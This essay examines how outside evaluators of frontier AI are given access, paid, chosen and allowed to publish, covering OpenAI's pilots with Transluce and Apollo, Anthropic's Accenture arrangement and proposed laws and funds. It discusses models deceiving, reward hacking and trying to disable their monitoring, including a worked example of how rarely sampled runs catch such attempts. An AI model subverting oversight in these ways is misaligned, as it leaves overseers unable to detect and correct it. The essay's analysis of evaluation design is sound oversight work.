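Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure it is supposed to do well on. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, examine many old transcripts and run some of their own tests. At least one of the models is for OpenAI's internal use only.

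Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI covers the cost of compute and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. Transluce could still lose future access, because the two organisations intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details.

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but the power to reject people could also keep out an especially critical researcher.

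Transluce can ask for more access during the visit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If it asks for 20 sets of transcripts and gets 12, for example, readers can consider what the other eight might have contained. A report that mentioned only "transcripts provided by OpenAI" would hide the gap. As with METR's table of redacted evidence, though, readers still won't have the missing material.

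Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The rule on internal models could bias the public report even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests detect deception in 90% of cases on a released model but only 40% on a more capable internal one. It could publish only the first figure, and readers may assume that the tests work about as well on OpenAI's newest models, which its staff already use. OpenAI's 2025 contracts also made results from unreleased models confidential, so the pilot keeps an existing limit on publication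 while letting evaluators see more.

The unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at the company. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Managers therefore can't keep a bad result from the board. Reporting to the committee is a weaker safeguard than publication, because the committee belongs to the organisation under review and outsiders can't see whether it acts.

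Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

### Information learned from employees

According to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's agreement doesn't let it publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

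Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the system's records or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the system was off. If the records are missing and OpenAI declines to provide the attestation, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

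The rule is sensible because employees can misremember or pass on rumours, and a large company's staff will sometimes contradict one another. A formal statement is also more useful to readers than an anonymous remark, because they can hold the company to it if it proves false. METR used written confirmations for a similar purpose in its first review of Anthropic.

But the rule leaves OpenAI in control of some of the most useful evidence. Employees often know about problems that nobody wrote down, and Apollo can't confirm those from records. Asking for an attestation could also reveal who had talked to Apollo, especially if only a few people knew the fact. OpenAI recently dismissed an employee over his communication with an evaluator, which gives others more reason to worry about being identified.

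Apollo's contact with employees is also limited. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and assessors approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who hasn't been approved therefore can't raise a serious concern in detail with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for obtaining statements about what assessors learn informally.

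Apollo can at least reveal these conditions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". The sponsors of the Danish drug trials also controlled publication, but none of the published articles mentioned it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful but hard to enforce. Much of the evidence for an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will also be confidential, so OpenAI could usually give a legitimate reason to redact it.

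### How limited access can produce a reassuring result

Apollo is assessing four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. A single clear case of attempted subversion during internal use would disprove the third claim, but finding none supports it only as far as Apollo has searched.

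Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring once in every 1,000 runs on average. If an evaluator examines n independent runs and recognises every attempt, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Runs examined | Chance of finding at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

With 500 runs, the evaluator will probably see no attempts and could truthfully report that. If the company ran the model a million times a day, there would still be about 1,000 attempts a day.

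A careful evaluator would report how high the true rate of attempts could be, given that 500 runs showed none. If the rate were one in 167, or 0.6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 500 runs (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below about one in 167. "No attempts found" sounds much more reassuring than "probably fewer than 6,000 attempts per million runs", but both describe the same result.

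The type of access matters as well as the number of runs. If the evaluator sees only the model's actions and can recognise half of the attempts from them, the chance of finding at least one attempt in 500 runs falls from 39% to 22%. Transluce will see raw chains of thought, which could raise that chance again.

The runs also need to differ from one another. If a model always misbehaves in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the others, 5,000 transcripts from different situations give the evaluator a 99% chance of finding the problem. If the transcripts come from only 50 situations repeated 100 times each, the chance falls to 5%, because the evaluator has effectively examined 50 cases.

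More runs can't help if the problem lies outside the evaluator's scope. Suppose a fault is equally likely to have entered in any of ten parts of a model's training, and each part leaves its own evidence. An evaluator who studies one part perfectly has only a 10% chance of finding the fault.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, less than a month after OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo publicly complained about how much it would be able to examine. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

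Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had, in his view, tried to influence OpenAI's decisions while talks were under way. The talks were continuing as of 5 December.

The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement, since OpenAI could have meant to start small and expand. But its November announcement had promised to give Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints in the first stage. Given the plurals, most readers would have expected more than one part of one model's training, although "selected" left the choice to OpenAI.

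Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, argued in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and that the announcement itself fell short of Altman's pledge. It judged the access insufficient to assess Apollo's four claims. Its founder, Sydney Von Arx, had earlier told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an ordinary employee could see what colleagues were discussing.

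OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, responded to such criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both points are reasonable, because a company that has never hosted such teams may want to test its security first, and outsiders rarely see training records.

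The critics are still right about the pledge. An employee doesn't need the company's permission for each substantive conversation with a colleague, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. He found OpenAI's claim about the accord plausible, and credited the company for starting the pilot without being forced to.

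The dispute matters beyond this pilot because OpenAI has cited outside assessors to argue against government-led oversight. According to Faisal, the company says the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. That argument depends on those organisations having enough access to find serious problems.

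Apollo's complaint shows that an evaluator can criticise its host during an assessment, at least once. Apollo can do little else, though, because OpenAI controls the access and can refuse to expand it. Apollo could withdraw, but then the public would learn even less.

Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. If OpenAI doesn't widen Apollo's access, those lists may have to include some of the four claims, and OpenAI would need other evidence to support them.

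## Payment, selection and independence rules for AI evaluators

No law sets the terms that OpenAI and Apollo are arguing over. Developers and evaluators mostly decide by private contract who pays for an evaluation, who does it and what the evaluator may publish. Illinois and the European Union now require some outside checks, and several groups of researchers have proposed taking the choice of evaluator away from developers.

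### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matches the evaluations that developers cited in 75 public system cards when releasing models to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, which is roughly two per system card, compared with nearly five by the developer.

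The same outside organisations appear in several developers' system cards, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders were matched with evaluators at random.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten evaluators each had two funders drawn at random from a list of 20. Each funder would support one evaluator on average, and the chance of any funder supporting five or more would be only about 3%, so chance would be a poor explanation if one did. But concentrated funding can have an innocent cause, because few foundations care about AI safety and those that do tend to back the same organisations. Even so, an evaluator that upsets one funder may have few others to turn to. If a major funder also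 owns part of a developer, every evaluator it supports has the same conflict of interest.

The study can include only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so its count of evaluators with developer money is a minimum. Its estimate of how concentrated the funding is could be too high if many small funders are undisclosed, or too low if the largest funders made undisclosed grants.

Voluntary disclosures have gaps. Epoch AI lists its work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind by year and project, including model evaluations for DeepMind in 2025 and an audit of FrontierMath data for OpenAI in 2026, but says it may leave out engagements under $30,000. That threshold is reasonable for an organisation with many clients, but a contract of that size could matter a great deal to a small evaluator. A list of funders also leaves out free credits, shares in the developer and evaluators' hopes of a job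 there.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic said that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Accenture will try to make the models misbehave, assess whether they pursue the goals Anthropic intended, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would be an average of at least $400 million a year. By comparison, donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August.

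*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though the company said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. Companies rarely criticise their own arrangements when announcing them, and this criticism is correct. However, pooled funding would replace only the evaluation fee and leave Accenture's other ties to Anthropic in place.

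According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under an earlier partnership, Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would have access to Claude Code. The two companies also set up a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude. Accenture therefore earns money from evaluating Claude, buys Claude for its own staff and profits when its clients use it.

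Suppose, with invented numbers, that Accenture earns $50 million a year from evaluating Claude and $500 million from helping clients install it. A critical report that put off a tenth of those clients would cost Accenture as much as losing the evaluation contract. A guaranteed evaluation fee wouldn't remove the incentive to soften a critical report.

Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture finished buying in March, leads the evaluation. Accenture (2026) announced that Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer at the same time. Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the staff who sell Claude, but that would be harder if one executive oversaw both.

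Accenture also has reasons to be strict. It would suffer if a model it had recommended harmed a client, and it is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, whereas a small nonprofit might not survive that loss. Nobody has yet shown that Accenture's commercial ties have changed a finding.

In October, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, it named Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators and said that early talks with Hugging Face were under way. Whether Accenture meets the standard depends partly on how easily its developers could switch from Claude Code to a competitor's tool.

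### AEF-1, a standard from the evaluators

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the standard covers access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and recusal (standing aside because of a conflict of interest). Adan and colleagues note that the standard also calls for enough time for a thorough assessment.

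Guidance published in 2025 by Conrad Stosz of Transluce and others would require evaluators to recuse themselves if they or an immediate family member directly owned shares in the company under evaluation. This removes an obvious incentive to be lenient, but it can also exclude experienced people. Many qualified evaluators used to work for developers, and former employees often can't sell their shares for some time.

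If other evaluators recorded their working conditions under AEF-1, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI, readers could compare their terms without reading differently worded contracts. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes independent evaluation as a young but growing field that doesn't yet amount to the "trust infrastructure" AI needs. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, takes no donations from companies.

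Evaluators wrote AEF-1, so it binds only developers that agree to it. A developer could also meet AEF-1's condition on pay and still control what testers publish, as OpenAI's 2025 contract clauses allowed.

### Legal duties in the European Union and Illinois

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audits begin in 2028.

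| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sign the Code | Large frontier developers |
| What outsiders do | Evaluate models for serious risks | Audit the developer's compliance once a year |
| Who hires them | The developer | The developer |
| Required qualities | "Adequately qualified" and "independent" | "Competent" and "financially independent" |

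The Code exempts a developer from outside evaluation of a particular risk in two main cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

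Both exceptions are reasonable. Repeating a long assessment for a minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a company can't hire evaluators when none are available. But the exception for minor updates relies on the developer's own comparison of its models, so a weak test of the new model could make it look similar to the old one. The second exception could reward a developer for offering terms that good evaluators would refuse. For example, a developer that allowed only a week of testing and demanded a veto over the report might find nobody willing to do the work.

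SB 315 requires developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with part of the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). That part also requires developers to publish a plan describing, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor might therefore confirm, without testing the model, that a developer had followed its plan. A vague plan would also be easier to follow than a demanding one.

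Illinois requires developers to hire a "financially independent" auditor, so the term must allow the auditor to take some money from the developer. It could mean that the auditor owns no shares in the developer, earns only a small part of its income from it, or does no other business with it. Accenture might qualify under one of these readings and fail under another. No audits are due until 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how strictly Illinois will apply the term.

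Other laws and bills take different approaches. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, reviewed eight American laws and proposals:

- California's SB 813 lets the state approve verification organisations, but doesn't require any developer to use one.
- Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five such organisations. Companies that pass a check can use it as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which gives them a reason to volunteer.
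- The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation that the Department of Commerce has licensed.
- Another federal draft would protect verification organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. It would also override some state laws on AI.

Legal protection could help evaluators publish critical findings without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. But it would also shield evaluators who did careless work, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that might hold a lenient evaluator accountable for a mistake.

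Kalkar and colleagues also object that most of these measures cover only catastrophic risks. They describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A threshold like that gives evaluators less reason to look for smaller harms. The objection is fair, but a narrow law could still be the right start if evaluators are scarce.

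### Companies pay, but do not choose

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. Their system would work as follows:

1. A law requires developers to pay fees into a fund, with the amount depending on the size of the company and the complexity of the work.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator assigns them to developers and pays them. Neither developers nor evaluators have a role in governing the administrator.
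3. Before testing, the evaluator records its question, methods and the evidence it needs. It must explain any later changes.
4. If the developer refuses to provide some of the evidence, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator may also conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so a developer can't pass by withholding information.
5. The oversight body checks a random selection of evaluations, along with the most important ones and any that attract credible complaints. Part of the fund pays for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator can veto.

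The recorded plan is a form of preregistration, and the random checks resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. But an administrator would need to match evaluators' skills to each job, which would leave more room for favouritism than Gujarat's random assignment of pollution auditors did.

The public would receive a standard statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. Only the developer and the oversight body would routinely receive the full report. This could protect confidential information, but readers might learn less than they do from METR's reviews of Anthropic, which explain METR's disagreements in detail.

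Kalkar and colleagues base much of their case on how banks shopped for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. That history is a good argument against letting companies choose their evaluators, but it doesn't prove that assigned evaluators would be accurate.

### Pools, trusts and public institutes

Under a simpler plan, developers would set up the fund themselves. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $60 billion would pay $30 million. A nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and reassign them to a different company after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

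Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum recruit the fund's founding members and provide its initial funding. The Forum represents the companies under evaluation, and those companies would also help decide who qualifies as an evaluator. No single developer could choose its own evaluator, but developers could still agree on criteria that excluded the strictest evaluators. The tobacco companies' research centre shows why pooling money from companies with the same interest is a weak safeguard.

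A trust could make it harder for a company to withdraw money after a bad report. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million to cover six years. Separate trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract. But Meta has to top up the trust periodically, so the board still depends on Meta's willingness to keep funding it.

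Governments could also fund evaluators. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public institutes that build and maintain tests of AI models and are legally insulated from the companies they evaluate. These would resemble the national laboratories that maintain measurement standards. An institute with stable funding could keep its staff between projects. Adan and colleagues found that all twelve African evaluation projects they studied relied on grants, credits or other resources that ran out when the project ended. An evaluator that must keep finding new funders may be reluctant to offend potential ones.

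### Rules on evaluators' conduct and access

Two other proposals would leave more of the present market in place. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Experiments suggest that disclosure alone is not enough, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

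Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Several of these researchers work at METR, Apollo, Transluce or Epoch AI, so they know the practical problems well but would also have to follow the rules they propose.

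Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, focus on embedded assessments. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior safety researchers. A developer could refuse a request only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. Evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected its conclusions.

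These terms provide for much more access than OpenAI has given its assessors. They do less to address how evaluators are selected, because a developer could choose a friendly evaluator, give it excellent access and still get a lenient report.

| Rule | Channel it targets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pay doesn't depend on the result | Conduct, interpretation | Choice of evaluator, hopes of repeat work |
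| Evaluators who own shares stand aside | Conduct, interpretation | Friendships, future jobs, the employer's other business |
| Cooling-off periods | Conduct, interpretation | Fees and later contracts |
| A fund assigns and pays evaluators | Selection | Access, redactions, pressure on the fund |
| Evaluators record a plan before testing | Design, reporting | A plan that asks the wrong question |
| Access like an employee's | Design | Choice of evaluator, publication |
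| Narrow redaction rights | Reporting | Key evidence that really is confidential |

Payment rules can't solve every problem. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November assessment.

A ban on selling other services would also miss some of the business ties between evaluators and developers. Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The Enron scandal was one reason, since Arthur Andersen had earned millions consulting for Enron while auditing it. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop AI evaluators from selling advice to the developers they evaluate. But much of Accenture's business with Anthropic consists of buying Claude and helping its own clients use it. A rule for AI evaluators would have to cover purchases and joint sales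 as well.

### Too few evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues warn that qualified evaluators are scarce and that many have close ties to developers' staff. Some rules would require more evaluators than others. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord needed an assessment every six months, and each assessment took four months, the planned length of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. A team could complete three assessments a year, so four teams could do all 12. Continuous assessment would require at least six teams, one for each company. The true numbers would be higher, because no team has every skill and independence rules would bar some people from assessing some companies.

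The shortage also limits what random assignment can achieve. Suppose a model's true score on a dangerous task is 50%, and the only four qualified evaluators would measure 48%, 45%, 42% and 37%. A developer that could choose would pick the evaluator that measures 37%, which is 13 points too low. Random assignment would stop the developer from picking the lowest score, but the result would still be seven points too low on average, because all four evaluators underestimate the true score.

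Evaluators may share errors because they have similar training, friends and beliefs about AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could create a "monoculture". They suggest tests of evaluators' skill, including some disguised as ordinary work, and a professional certificate that evaluators would have to renew. Neither the criteria nor the institutions for such a certificate exist yet. A strict requirement introduced too early could further reduce the supply of evaluators or favour large firms that can afford the paperwork.

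### Security and cost

Developers have good reasons to worry about outside evaluators in their offices, who may accidentally see trade secrets or leave with information that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off the premises. They also suggest cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, although these could make evaluation a less attractive job.

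Some of these precautions could give the developer influence over the evaluation. A company that supervises evaluators can see which files they open and whom they talk to. If it also vets them, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, it can turn away its critics. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body, or a third party it hires, do the security checks instead. That would protect the information without letting the developer choose its evaluators, provided the body could do the checks well.

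Embedded evaluators also take up developers' staff time, and Charnock and colleagues accept that this could slow other work. To limit the disruption, they recommend standard contracts and a dedicated contact person. The fees look affordable for the largest companies. Koivula and Tlaie estimate a contribution of $10 million to $50 million, far below the average of at least $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest under its agreement with Accenture. Smaller developers would find the fees harder to afford, which is the reason for basing them on company size.

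### Pressure from governments

Taking control of evaluations away from developers may give more of it to governments, which have their own interests. A government that wants its country's companies to lead in AI, or uses their models in its armed forces, might prefer a reassuring report. It might also want a harsh report on a company that has opposed it. The Environmental Protection Agency's latest grant to the Health Effects Institute suggests that public funders can share an industry's aims.

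Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body may need protection from political changes, funding restrictions and government limits on salaries. It could be a nonprofit, like the American organisation that accredits engineering degrees. A fee set by law would also be harder to cut than a yearly grant after an unwelcome report. But Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget, which would give that body some power over the fund. Brundage and colleagues' proposed "auditor of auditors" has a similar weakness, because the government would have final approval of its standards.

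Some political influence is hard to avoid in a system that has legal power over developers. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts among the problems that need more research. Shares and fees are easier to check than these conflicts because an evaluator can declare them on a form.
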